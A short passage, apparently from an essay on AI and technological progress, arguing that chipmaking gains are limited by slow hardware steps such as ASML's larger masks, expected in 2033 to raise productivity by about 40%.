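Progress might also depend on the steps that are slowest to improve. TechSpot reports that ASML expects the larger masks to raise productivity by 40% when they arrive in 2033. Spread over the seven years from 2026, that is about 5% a year. Designers can make better use of existing machines in the meantime. AI might bring the date forward, but ASML's engineers would still have to build and test the new machines and install them in fabs before the loop could benefit.
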